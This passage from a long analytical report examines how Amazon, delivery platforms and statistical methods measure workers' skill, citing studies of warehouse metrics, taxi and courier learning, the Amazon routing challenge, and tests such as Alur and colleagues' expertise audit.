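Amazon's planners argued that they could not measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement, according to IT之家. They have a point, because an overridden recommendation has no result to record. If managers reject most of the bad recommendations, the ones they follow will make the software look better than it is. Letting the software make mistakes may have helped with AutoFlow. Shobe told Bloomberg Businessweek that the early message was to let the train "run into the wall" and learn from it.

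But complete enforcement would create a different gap in the records. In the example, Amazon would learn that 20 in 100 recommendations leave an area short, but not that one manager would have prevented 16 of those shortages and the other only four, because neither could act on what they knew. Older override records would help only until the software, the building or the managers changed. Counting fewer manual changes as success would add to the problem, since the count falls equally whether a good or a bad override disappears.

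Amazon could collect both kinds of evidence by enforcing the recommendations on randomly chosen shifts and letting managers override them, with a brief reason, on the others. It would need to compare packages handled with total paid hours for the whole building, because moving hours between activities does not change that total. Amazon's roadmap also includes limits on how far managers may depart from the recommendations. At the Chinese vending-machine company, limiting overrides with a cap on reductions removed the harmful ones and kept much of the benefit of the rest.

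### Rate, takt time and idle time

Full Facility Load Balancing decides how many people each area needs. Other Amazon systems measure the people. The Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate committee that covers health and labour, describes three measures of warehouse work:

- **Rate** is the number of times a worker must complete a task each hour.
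- **Takt time** is the time allowed for each task.
- **Idle time**, also called time off task, is time when the worker is not actively completing a task.

Rate and takt time measure the same pace in different units. In the online communities that Cheon and Erickson studied, workers said the standard for new pickers was a little over 200 items an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and the peak-season standard was 420, or one every 8.6 seconds.

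Workers scan their badges, then each item and each shelf or container, and the system measures the time between scans. After a gap of a few minutes, it records time off task. Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* reports, based on documents from a labour dispute at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse, that managers must ask the person with the most time off task to account for each unproductive period. Time off task includes going to the toilet, talking to colleagues and navigational errors. A picker who works at 300 items an hour but stops for six minutes to help a colleague therefore finishes the hour with 270 items and may have to explain the gap.

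Amazon denies that its workers have quotas, but the Senate HELP Committee's staff say this is false. The staff conducted 135 interviews and received more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from workers. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of which were training materials for first-aid staff. Workers who answer an inquiry into injuries are not a random sample. Their evidence can show that these measures exist and lead to discipline, but it is weaker evidence of how strictly a typical warehouse applies them.

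The committee's staff also describe an internal Amazon study, Project Elderwand, that identified an upper limit on picking rates to prevent back injuries. Pickers regularly exceeded the limit, and Amazon declined to impose it. Above such a limit, picking faster raises injury risk as well as output, so a system that assigned extra work to the fastest pickers could be giving it to the people most likely to get hurt.

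### Work that the scanner misses

EunJeong Cheon spent two years following three online communities of Amazon warehouse workers and interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 states. None was a manager, most were in their twenties, and she had no access to the warehouses. The interviews are good evidence of how the records come to differ from the work, but they cannot establish how often this happens. People who swap tips online may also know more ways to influence their numbers than most of their colleagues.

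Scanners track what workers call direct roles, such as picking, packing and stowing (putting items on shelves), but not indirect roles, such as restocking stations or clearing away empty containers. One worker who taught others had to enter a code by hand, because otherwise the computer would have shown no activity. Another Amazon tool, Right Link Station, automatically records when support staff sign in, according to IT之家. A sign-in shows that somebody is doing the job but not how well, so a good teacher and a poor one would have the same record.

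Even in direct roles, the rate does not measure much of what makes the work hard. Workers told Cheon and Erickson that a stopped conveyor belt counted against them, and that they got no extra credit for large items or for problem orders they could not finish. One worker wanted Amazon to reward people who took on such work.

When the system records time off task, the worker explains what happened, and the manager decides whether to accept the explanation and correct the record. Cheon and Erickson call these managers "context probers". The corrections bring soft information into the data, but they depend on whom the manager believes, so recorded idle time partly reflects how well workers get on with their manager. After the system logged an hour of one worker's work as a break, the worker felt lucky to be on good terms with management, because the same error could cause problems for others.

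### How workers keep their numbers up

Workers also described "tricks" for improving their numbers or getting some rest. Cheon and Erickson did not measure output, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

| Trick | Effect on the record | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Log out for five minutes when a picking route is too spread out, in the hope of a better one | Higher rate | Someone else gets the poor route |
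| Pick many small items first, then the bulky ones | A high rate early on, which leaves time for slow items | Little change |
| Scan one of ten identical books, and its shelf, ten times, then shelve all ten together | Shorter takt time | Perhaps faster, with stock errors if the count is wrong |
| Print the barcodes and scan them in one place | Higher rate, with false locations | Fewer trips, by one worker's account |
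| Open a menu screen before going to the toilet | The timer leaves out the pause | A short break |

Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as work games, an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy. In the factory he studied, workers made a game of beating their quota. The game relieved boredom and gave them some sense of control, and it also raised output for the employer. Cheon and Erickson think most of the warehouse tricks also serve management's interests, because they keep rates high.

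Shelving ten books at once may save effort, but logging out to get a better route only passes the poor one to a colleague. Suppose two equally skilled pickers both pick 300 items an hour on compact routes and 200 on spread-out ones. If one gets compact routes 70% of the time and the other 30%, their rates are 270 and 230 items an hour. The first looks 17% faster only because they know when to log out.

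Long-serving workers have had more time to learn how to deal with the system, so experience can raise a person's rate through that skill as well as through skill at the work. A firm that found a link between experience and rate would not know how much each skill contributed.

### Recovering skill from picking records

The distortion from unequal routes is fairly easy to remove, because the scanner also records where each item was. A warehouse can compare each picker's time with the usual time for the same kind of route, and the two pickers in the example then get equal results. One worker who had helped managers with the numbers told Cheon and Erickson that the logs could show that people were 10% slower in a particular aisle.

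The same records can also show who is better at what. In operations research, Matusiak and colleagues (2017) measured the skills of individual order pickers and found that assigning orders accordingly saved time. In an invented example, Ana can pick 300 small items an hour or 120 bulky ones, and Ben can pick 240 small or 160 bulky. The warehouse needs 2,400 small items and 1,200 bulky ones. If each picker takes half of both kinds, the work takes 17.75 hours in total. If Ana picks all the small items and Ben all the bulky ones, it takes 15.5 hours, a saving of 13%. The saving would be smaller if the differences between the two pickers were smaller.

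However, the better assignment makes the ordinary rate misleading. When they shared the work equally, Ana picked 200 items an hour and Ben picked 206. When each does what they are best at, Ana picks 300 and Ben picks 160. A manager who still judged people by raw rate would warn Ben for doing the job the software rightly gave him. Ben would also be lifting bulky items all day, so the warehouse might have to give up some of the saving to protect his back.

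Glock and colleagues have studied warehouse pickers who leave their prescribed routes. A picker may do this out of knowledge, for convenience or by mistake, just as an Alibaba packer may when choosing a different box. Comparing scan times on similar orders can help to tell which. A picker who regularly finishes faster when off the route probably knows something useful, such as which aisle gets congested in the morning.

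Company records cover every worker and thousands of tasks, which neither leaked messages nor 16 interviews can do. But they include the effects of the tricks. If someone prints barcodes and scans them in one place, the log will contain visits to shelves that nobody made. An analyst could exclude cases where a picker appears to cross the building in two seconds, but would have more trouble spotting a worker who scans the printed codes at a believable pace. The records also do not cover roles that involve no scanning. If "chasing" is one of them, they would not show whether Henry is better at it than Henrietta.

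## Delivery and ride-hailing platforms in use

Couriers and drivers on delivery and ride-hailing platforms have no shift manager who can argue with the software or work around it, as Amazon's warehouse managers could. The app offers them jobs directly, and they can override it only by declining a job or doing it differently than the app suggests. Since no supervisor with soft information takes part, a driver's knowledge of a district can affect who gets a job only if the records reflect it.

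### How a platform matches jobs to workers

Ride-hailing apps typically assign each ride automatically, and drivers cannot browse the alternatives. Some delivery platforms leave more to the worker. Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Learning on the Go*, studied an American company whose workers pick a customer's order from the shelves of a shop and drive it to the customer's home. Its system works like this:

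1. The worker declares their hours and preferred region for the day.
2. The app lists every available order there, with the estimated pay, the items, the locations and the delivery window.
3. An algorithm marks some orders as recommended, based on factors such as the worker's location, past performance, availability and customer ratings.
4. The worker takes any order, recommended or not. The platform sells some orders only in pairs, and workers can also combine orders themselves.
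5. The company pays for each order according to its size, complexity and distance. Customers may add tips, and the company pays bonuses for targets such as delivering at busy times.

Jiang and Sinchaisri could describe these factors because they worked with the company. They do not name acceptance rate or predicted delivery time, though "past performance" might include either.

Without a company's help, researchers have to infer its rules for assigning orders from the results. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) found that Chinese couriers whose deliveries took 7.5 to 12.5 minutes on average completed the most orders per day, and those who averaged over 20 minutes completed far fewer. A platform that gave fast couriers more work could produce this pattern, but so could short trips in a crowded district. The fastest couriers did not complete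 the most orders, which does not fit a simple reward for speed. Acceptance rate is even harder to study from outside, because data on completed orders do not include refused offers.

Predicted arrival times can easily leave out drivers' local knowledge. Suppose a passenger is waiting at one of a large hospital's entrances. One driver is four minutes away but would need five more to find the right entrance, while another is six minutes away and would need only one more. Software that allows every driver the same time to find the entrance would send the first driver, and the passenger would wait two minutes longer than necessary.

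### What taxi drivers learn

The best measurements of drivers' local knowledge come from New York's yellow taxis in 2009, before ride-hailing apps. These taxis could pick up only people who hailed them or queued at a rank, so drivers had to find their own customers. *Learning by Driving* (Haggag, McManus and Paci, 2017) compared 1,771 new drivers with 4,522 experienced ones. It mostly measured earnings in the hour after the third drop-off of a shift, because passengers choose where they get out, which leaves drivers in easy or hard places to find the next customer largely regardless of skill.

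| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| A new driver's hundredth shift and first shift | Earnings 7% higher |
| First-shift and experienced drivers, easiest quarter of places and times | Earnings 2% lower |
| First-shift and experienced drivers, hardest quarter | Earnings 14% lower |
| About 380 earlier drop-offs in the same district and none | Earnings about 4% higher |

As drivers gained experience in a district, they also found their next passenger there faster, while experience elsewhere had no clear effect. So drivers learn useful things about an area, and they learn them quickly. Earnings levelled off after about 40 shifts, and new drivers needed about 67 shifts to catch up in the hardest places. Inexperience cost a new driver $344 over the first 100 shifts, or 1.4% of fares.

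The second and third rows of the table show how the performance gap between first-shift and experienced drivers varies by task type. Experienced drivers earned about $20 in the hour after a drop-off in the hardest quarter of places and $33 in the easiest. At those rates, a first-shift driver would earn nearly $3 less than an experienced one in a hard place, but only about 70 cents less in an easy one. If an experienced driver in an easy place swapped with a first-shift driver in a hard one, their combined earnings would rise by just over $2.

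Taxi fleets tended to do the opposite, because seniority rules gave experienced drivers the more lucrative shifts. As a result, without adjustment for when and where people drove, earnings appeared to rise by 23% over the first 100 shifts, about three times the real improvement. A platform that used raw earnings to measure the value of experience would also overestimate it if its experienced drivers got the better hours.

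### Couriers who stop following recommendations

Jiang and Sinchaisri studied 1.2 million orders handled by 5,292 workers in New York City from November 2022 to October 2023. New workers' on-time rate improved over roughly their first 350 orders, then levelled off. Some of this improvement may reflect weaker workers leaving, so they also estimated how the same workers changed as they gained experience.

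These estimates are small. A hundred earlier orders at the same shop were associated with an on-time rate about 0.6 percentage points higher, and a hundred at other shops with almost the same gain. Experience at the same shop mattered more for speed, adding about 0.9 items an hour compared with 0.6 for experience elsewhere. Much of a courier's skill therefore seems to carry over from one shop to another, whereas the Pennsylvania heart surgeons' practice at other hospitals had almost no measurable benefit.

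Workers who went on to complete at least 129 orders readily chose recommended orders at first. After about 50 orders, recommendations no longer had a clear effect on their choices. These workers may have learned which orders suited them better than the algorithm could, but Jiang and Sinchaisri did not test whether the orders they chose turned out better than the recommended ones would have.

The same workers did not reject the software in general. Pairs made by the platform accounted for more than half of their orders, and these workers combined orders themselves less often than workers who stayed for a shorter time.

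### Software that helps weaker drivers most

Software can learn some of a taxi driver's knowledge from trip records if that knowledge is largely about where passengers are likely to be. AI Navi, an app tested in Yokohama, Japan, predicts demand and suggests a route for an empty taxi. In December 2019 its developer gave it free to about 500 drivers, who could switch it on whenever they liked. *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2022) analysed 62,309 searches for a passenger by 520 drivers.

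Kanazawa and colleagues found that the app shortened drivers' searches for passengers by about 5%. They compared each driver's searches with and without it, and adjusted for the part of the city, the date and the hour. Before these adjustments, searches averaged 15.6 minutes with the app on and 11.7 with it off, but drivers tended to switch it on when passengers were scarce.

The drivers were ranked by how quickly they had found passengers in the previous two months. The app cut search times by 7% for the least skilled third, 6% for the middle third, and essentially zero for the most skilled. The estimate for the top group is imprecise, so a modest benefit is possible. Drivers in the upper and lower halves of the ranking followed the suggested routes about equally often, so the skilled drivers were not simply ignoring the advice.

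The app narrowed the gap between the top and bottom thirds of drivers by 14%. Some of the remaining gap may come from skills that a demand map does not teach. For instance, a driver can stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people on the pavement can see the taxi, and avoid driving behind another empty taxi. Neither skill is hard to describe, so a better app could teach them too.

The trial wasn't randomised, although a check based on where the previous passenger had got out gave similar results. Drivers used the app in only 5% of searches, and 61% never tried it. The app saved less skilled drivers about a minute per search, which they may not have noticed. If every taxi in the city had used it, drivers might have competed for the same passengers and lost some of the gain.

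Ride-hailing platforms go further, because they find passengers for drivers. This makes experienced drivers' knowledge of where to look for passengers much less valuable, but not their knowledge of the streets. In New York, drivers carried passengers about 5% faster in their hundredth shift than in their first, after adjustment for trip length.

### The last-mile routing challenge

Amazon's van drivers receive a computed order for their stops and often change it. *Just Passing Through* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun) quotes Amazon's explanation that drivers know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad, where they can park and which stops go well together. In March 2021, Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched a contest to extract this knowledge from past routes. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*,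 describe its aim as producing routes that reflect the "tacit knowledge of seasoned drivers".

Entrants received 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers had driven in 2018 in and around Seattle, Los Angeles, Austin, Chicago and Boston. Routes averaged 148 stops. The data included each stop's approximate location, its packages, any delivery window, the travel time to every other stop and the order in which the driver made the stops. Amazon rated 2,718 of the routes high, 3,292 medium and 102 low. Merchán and colleagues say the ratings drew on delivery defects, productivity, customer satisfaction and the driver's experience, but give no formula.

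*Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports 229 teams, and the organisers evaluated 45 final submissions. Each program had up to 12 hours to learn from the past routes and four hours to propose an order of stops for about 3,000 new routes, all rated high. The score compared each proposed order with the driver's by multiplying two measures of the difference, one based only on the positions of the stops in the sequence and the other also on the travel distances between them. A perfect match scored zero, so a team gained nothing by finding a faster route than the driver's.

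| Team | Prize | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Passing Through | $100,000 | 0.0248 | Shortest route, subject to rules found in past routes |
| Permission Denied | $50,000 | 0.0353 | Order the zones first, then the stops within each |
| Sky is the Limit | $25,000 | 0.0391 | Shortest route, with travel times adjusted by zone |

The winners describe an improved version of their method in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (Cook, Held and Helsgaun, 2021). They first calculated the fastest possible routes for 1,107 of the high-rated examples. These routes took three hours and one minute on average, while the drivers' own routes took three hours and 24 minutes, or 12.9% longer. The team concluded that the drivers were probably following constraints that travel time did not capture, and looked for patterns in their routes.

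Their program makes small changes to a route and keeps a change only if it shortens the route without breaking the rules any more than before. It repeats the search many times and picks the finished route $T$ with the lowest value of

$$v(T) = 1500 \times \text{pen}(T) + \text{len}(T),$$

where $\text{len}(T)$ is the travel time in seconds and $\text{pen}(T)$ measures how badly the route breaks the rules. One unit of penalty therefore counts as much as 25 minutes of driving.

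### What the winning methods recovered

The most obvious pattern involved zones, the small planning areas into which Amazon divides a city. All three winning teams relied on them, and the third-placed team adjusted its travel times using zones alone. But Amazon, not the drivers, had drawn the zones. Cook and colleagues think that the broad shape of the routes probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the local adjustments from the drivers. Amazon did not release the computed routes, so entrants could not separate the drivers' changes from the algorithms' output. A good score therefore shows that a program can imitate the finished route, much of which may not have depended on the driver's expertise.

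The extra 23 minutes are equally hard to interpret, since they may reflect sensible parking, delivery windows, the way the van was loaded, or habit. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticises the contest for ignoring how long the route takes. In its example, the driver's route took 177 minutes, and a similar planned one would have taken 174.5.

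The contest was well suited to finding drivers' regular preferences. The second-placed team reversed some of its sequences because drivers tended to visit stops with more packages first, other things being equal. A program can copy this habit without encoding the reason for it. If drivers do it to make room in a full van, the program will still do it when the van is half empty.

Rare events are harder to learn. If a street floods twice in 6,112 routes, a model has almost no examples to learn from. Even on ordinary routes, the second-placed team's machine-learning models could not beat simpler route planning. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) attributes this to the small number of examples. The data also left out who drove each route, to protect drivers' privacy. Entrants could therefore learn what a typical good driver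 does, but not which drivers are better on which routes, and an assignment system would need that information.

Amazon has the computed routes and presumably knows who drove them. It could check whether the routes a driver changed had fewer failed deliveries or took less time than similar routes driven as planned. The same kind of comparison would separate expertise from convenience among Alibaba's packers.

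### What customers see and rate

A customer rating measures how a delivery seemed to someone who saw little of it. Meng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Becomes Judgment*, interviewed 23 customers and 17 couriers on Chinese food delivery platforms. Customers watched the courier's position on a map and often took a dot that stopped moving as a sign of laziness. The courier might be waiting for the kitchen or have lost phone signal. One customer criticised a courier who turned out to be passing through an area with poor coverage. Customers also took the predicted arrival time as a promise, although the courier had not made one.

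Customer ratings are biased against couriers who get orders from slow restaurants or in areas with bad reception. But low ratings are sometimes deserved. One courier admitted that some colleagues take on too many orders and follow winding routes as a result.

Several couriers changed how they worked because they knew customers were watching. One knew faster local shortcuts but often kept to the app's route, because the shortcuts passed through places with no signal, where the courier would disappear from the customer's map. Another sometimes delivered a more distant order first because its status looked more likely to provoke a complaint. In these cases the couriers didn't use their local knowledge, so their records look like those of couriers who have none. Software that learned travel times from such trips would also treat the slower route as normal.

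Meng and colleagues recruited their interviewees through social media, so the interviews cannot show how common it is for couriers to adjust their behaviour, and some did not adjust it at all. The couriers' suggestions would improve both the proxy and their working lives. One wanted the app to record when couriers reach and leave the restaurant. The platform could then subtract the kitchen's delay before judging the courier.

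Ratings also do a poor job of distinguishing workers when nearly everyone gets the top score. Suppose one courier gets one star on 2% of jobs and another on 4%, and both get five stars on the rest. Their long-run averages are 4.92 and 4.84, although the second upsets twice as many customers. After 100 ratings each, the second courier will look at least as good as the first about a quarter of the time. A platform that sends the best orders to the courier with the higher average would therefore often reward luck.

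### An experiment with a riders' union

Couriers might make better use of what they know if they could choose their orders. Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, tested this in an experiment with one of the largest delivery riders' unions in Asia. They randomly placed riders from a food delivery app with about 60% of its market in three groups. The first group had no say in which orders the algorithm assigned them, the second chose from a list that the AI recommended, and the third worked without the AI.

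In the research summary *Algorithm As Boss Or Coworker*, Kyung reports that riders who chose orders from a list took longer to deliver than riders who were assigned orders, but made more profit. The riders who chose their orders also reported feeling more proficient and autonomous than either of the other groups.

The higher profit could come from expertise, if riders avoided restaurants they knew to be slow or buildings they knew to be hard to enter. It could also come from taking the best-paid orders and leaving the rest to others, as Amazon's pickers do when they log out to avoid a poor route. That would help the riders who choose first but could not help everyone. The slower deliveries suggest that riders were not choosing mainly for speed, and they may have left customers slightly worse off. To test whether choice improves matching overall, a platform would have to let every rider in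 some cities choose orders, then compare total deliveries, waiting times and earnings with cities where the algorithm assigns them.

### How gig work differs from fire command

New York taxi drivers made roughly 20 trips a shift, and their earnings levelled off after about 45 shifts, or 900 fares. After each fare, a driver learned within minutes whether a guess about where to find the next passenger was right. Such frequent practice with quick feedback comes close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Fire commanders get far less practice with the unusual fires that are most challenging.

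Drivers learn from repeating similar trips, and those trips also give the platform plenty of data. It can compare two couriers on hundreds of similar trips, and it can replace some of what they know with a forecast, as the Yokohama app did. Most of the local knowledge in these studies is therefore tacit only because nobody has asked for it or recorded it properly. Speed and punctuality are reasonable proxies for this work if the platform adjusts for the hour, the place and the restaurant.

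Couriers and drivers also face rare situations, such as a passenger who falls ill or a street that suddenly becomes dangerous. A courier's five-star ratings for delivering a hundred meals hot are almost no help in predicting how that courier would handle such a situation.

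## Statistical methods for finding expertise in work records

Ratings and speeds summarise much larger records, which may also contain each person's predictions, the outcome of each case and the recommendations people rejected. Statisticians have several methods of looking for expertise in such data, none of which requires the expert to explain anything. With most of them, statisticians can learn more about a group of workers than about any one worker, which is a drawback for a system that has to choose a person.

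### Testing whether an expert knows something extra

The lens model shows that an expert can know things the records lack and still predict less accurately than a formula, so comparing their accuracy does not reveal whether the expert has this extra knowledge. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such knowledge.

The test starts by supposing that the expert has no extra knowledge. Among cases with identical records, the expert's judgments would then be unrelated to how the cases turned out. In symbols,

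$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $\hat{Y}$ is the expert's judgment and $X$ is everything on record about the case. The analyst checks this as follows:

1. Pair up cases whose records are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's real judgments.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two judgments, so that each case gets the judgment the expert made about the other. Count the errors again.
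4. Repeat the third step many times, with new coin tosses.
5. Work out how often the swapped judgments do at least as well as the real ones. If this rarely happens, the expert can probably tell apart cases that look the same on record.

Suppose an operator in the control-room example predicts whether each alarm will lead to an upset, and the plant finds 40 pairs of alarms with identical records. In 32 pairs, she made the same prediction about both alarms or both turned out the same way, so swapping her predictions would not change the number of errors. In each of the other eight, only one alarm led to an upset, and she predicted an upset for only one. She picked the right alarm in seven of these pairs. Coin tosses would do at least as well only 3.5% of the time (nine times in 256). Alur and colleagues toss a coin to settle ties, which lowers the figure to 2%. This is fairly good evidence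 that she notices something the records leave out, even if she wrongly predicts so many upsets that a formula would beat her overall.

### Emergency physicians and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospital emergency departments. The physician on duty decides whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, adds up points for recorded facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the case was serious, which they defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

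| Rule for admitting patients | Patients admitted | Decisions that were right | Serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Physicians admitted nearly everyone, although only about 42% of cases were serious. A cut-off of 1 on the score caught almost as many serious cases with fewer unnecessary admissions. A hospital looking only at these figures might conclude that the physicians added nothing.

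The test instead indicated that physicians were using information that the score lacks. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs, all with identical values for the nine facts behind the score, swapping the physicians' decisions added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only two. Among all 1,808 possible pairs, including 265 imperfect matches, swapping added errors in 66 and removed them in four. Chance would produce either result less than once in a thousand times.

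That information need not be tacit. For example, the score ignores whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can learn by asking. The apparent expertise may not reflect medical skill either. If one of the three hospitals had sicker patients and admitted more of them, pairing patients from different hospitals would make its physicians look perceptive. The analyst can check for this by pairing only patients from the same hospital.

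The result also applies to the physicians as a group, not to each one individually. Only 70 of the 1,808 pairs, or about one in 26, changed the number of errors when swapped. A single physician would need at least five such pairs, all in her favour, to reach the usual standard of evidence. At that rate, she would need about 260 patients with this condition, and probably more, because close matches are harder to find among one physician's patients.

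Finally, the test assumes that the judgment does not change the outcome. This was roughly true at these hospitals, where a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment. But an electrician who takes on a fault affects the outcome, so the test does not suit most assigned work. It might suit supervisors. A plant could ask a supervisor to predict whether each job will succeed with the person already assigned, then check whether the predictions separate successes from failures among jobs and people that look alike on record.

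### Cases that look the same to the software

An assignment system must also identify which cases to send to the expert. In the emergency data, 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups whose members had identical records, and most groups contained only a few people. An analyst who tested every group separately at the usual 5% level would expect about 33 false discoveries.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, use larger groups instead. They put cases together if no model of a chosen kind can usefully tell them apart. Formally, a group $S$ is indistinguishable if, for every such model $f$,

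$$|\mathrm{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small number. Within the group, in other words, the model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcomes. The analyst then predicts the outcome in each group from the expert's judgment. Alur and colleagues prove that this reduces the average squared error, compared with any of the models, by at least

$$4\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y, \hat{Y})^2 - 2\alpha,$$

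with the covariance taken within the group.

For example, suppose half the cases in a group are serious, the expert calls half of them serious, and she is right about 70% of the serious cases and 70% of the others. The covariance between her calls and the outcomes is 0.1. A model that cannot tell the cases apart does best by predicting a 50% risk for all of them, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. Predicting 70% when the expert says a case is serious and 30% when she does not reduces the error to 0.21.

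In the emergency data, the researchers used simple decision trees as the models and got seven groups. Physicians' decisions still carried information about patients within these groups. Adding those decisions reduced the squared error from 0.144 to 0.136 in patients held back for testing, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

For each group, a hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the physician. One such policy consulted physicians only about the group where their judgment added most and automated 86% of decisions. Of the patients who did not need admission, it admitted 53.6%, compared with the physicians' 77.0%. But it also admitted only 97.4% of serious cases, compared with their 99.7%. Among the 724 test patients, the policy would make roughly 100 fewer unnecessary admissions and miss seven more serious cases. Clinical guidelines call for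 catching at least 99% of serious cases, so a hospital probably could not adopt it. Still, the method addresses the right problem, because it directs the expert's time to cases where the records are least informative and the expert's judgment helps.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) tested the approach on 500 chest X-rays, with three radiologists and eight models from a public competition. The task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. But among the 148 X-rays that all eight models called positive, the radiologists could partly separate the true cases from the false ones.

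The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. That radiologist therefore made 41 errors, another made 51, and the models made 42. The radiologists had extra information, but giving them these X-rays would barely have changed the number of errors and might have increased it. Whether to do so depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to report one that isn't there. The models were already a few years old, and a newer one might tell some of the 148 patients apart by itself.

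Another limit remains even with more data. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) analyse systems that send each case to either a person or a model. They prove that the system has to locate the cases where the person does better, which is generally impossible when the person relies on information the system cannot observe.

The same problem arises in choosing between two people. Suppose that half the faults with a certain description make a noise. Daniel, the electrician from the earlier example, fixes 95% of the noisy ones and 60% of the silent ones, while a colleague fixes 80% of both. Daniel's average is 77.5%, so software that has only the description sends every fault to the colleague, and 80% get fixed. If Daniel got the noisy faults and the colleague got the silent ones, 87.5% would get fixed. The software can divide them this way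 only if someone on the spot reports the noise or the plant installs a microphone.

### Scoring people when nobody knows the right answer

All of these methods need outcomes, and some work never produces a clear one. An alternative is to have several people judge the same cases and work out from their answers alone who is reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for medical records when the patient's true condition is unknown. The procedure goes back and forth between the cases and the people:

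1. Guess the right answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each person's error rates, separately for each type of case.
3. Use those rates to work out the most probable answers again, with more weight on the people who seem reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

In the third step, the probability that a case belongs to type $k$ is proportional to

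$$\pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_j},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the type is and $\theta_{j,k,y_j}$ is the estimated chance that person $j$ would give the answer they gave if the case were of type $k$.

This can work in an expert's favour. If there are two equally common types of case, one person the method rates as 95% accurate outweighs three it rates as 70% accurate, but not four.

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) provide software for the method and several extensions. They note that the original procedure often estimates error rates of exactly 0% or 100%, which is seldom believable. Their version starts from a weak assumption that everyone is right about 60% of the time and updates it using the data. They also cover an extension that uses other people's results to help estimate each person's accuracy. In simulations and examples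 by its developers, this generally improved the predictions. It makes the estimate for someone with few cases more stable, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual expert towards the average.

The method's main weakness is that it assumes people make mistakes independently. Suppose five operators classify 100 alarms as harmless or serious. All five correctly classify 60 as harmless and 30 as serious. The other ten are serious but look harmless on the screen. Four operators judge from the screen and call them harmless, while the fifth hears the pump and calls them serious.

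The majority vote labels all ten disputed alarms harmless. The four operators then seem to have made no mistakes, while the fifth seems to have wrongly called 10 of 70 harmless alarms serious, an error rate of 14%. Repeating the steps does not help, because four apparently perfect records outweigh one imperfect one. In reality, the fifth operator made no mistakes and the others missed the same quarter of the serious alarms. If they had missed different alarms, the method would have been much more likely to identify who was right. The plant can fix this by finding out what happened after a few of the disputed alarms.

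Scoring people by how often they agree with the majority of their peers has the same weakness in a simpler form. The four operators would score 100% and the fifth 90%. The score uses only people's answers to cases, unlike peer nomination, in which colleagues name the person they consider best. It works when most of the group know what they are doing. The X-ray study also relied on peer agreement, because it took its correct answers from a majority vote of five other radiologists. If one of the three radiologists under test had seen something all five missed, the study would have counted it as an error.

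### Consistency as a sign of skill

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio avoids comparing people with each other. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed it for work such as grading essays or sentencing offenders, where there is no agreed right answer. They reasoned that an expert should respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case on different occasions. A person judges each of several cases at least twice, and the analyst calculates

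$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}.$$

Discrimination measures how much the person's ratings vary between cases, and inconsistency measures how much they vary between repeats of the same case.

The ratio has done reasonably well in tests. In realistic simulations of air traffic control, controllers with higher ratios made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart. The ratio also fell when there were more aircraft to handle, and it kept rising with training after simple accident counts had stopped improving.

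However, a high ratio does not guarantee that the judgments are right. In the example below, two operators listen twice to recordings of three faults and rate how serious each one is. The first two faults are equally serious, but one is louder.

| | Quiet fault | Louder fault | Loudest fault | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who judges by loudness | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Operator who knows the machine | 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 8, 9 | 21 |

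The two operators are equally consistent, but the second scores lower because she knows that a difference in sound does not matter. An expert can also lose points for inconsistency if the organisation treats two cases as repeats but she notices a real difference between them.

The ratio gives a separate result for each person, and a plant can collect the data in an afternoon. It is probably most useful for finding unreliable people, since somebody who rates the same recording 3 in the morning and 8 after lunch cannot be right both times. It is less useful for choosing the best of several consistent people.

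### Learning by assigning work

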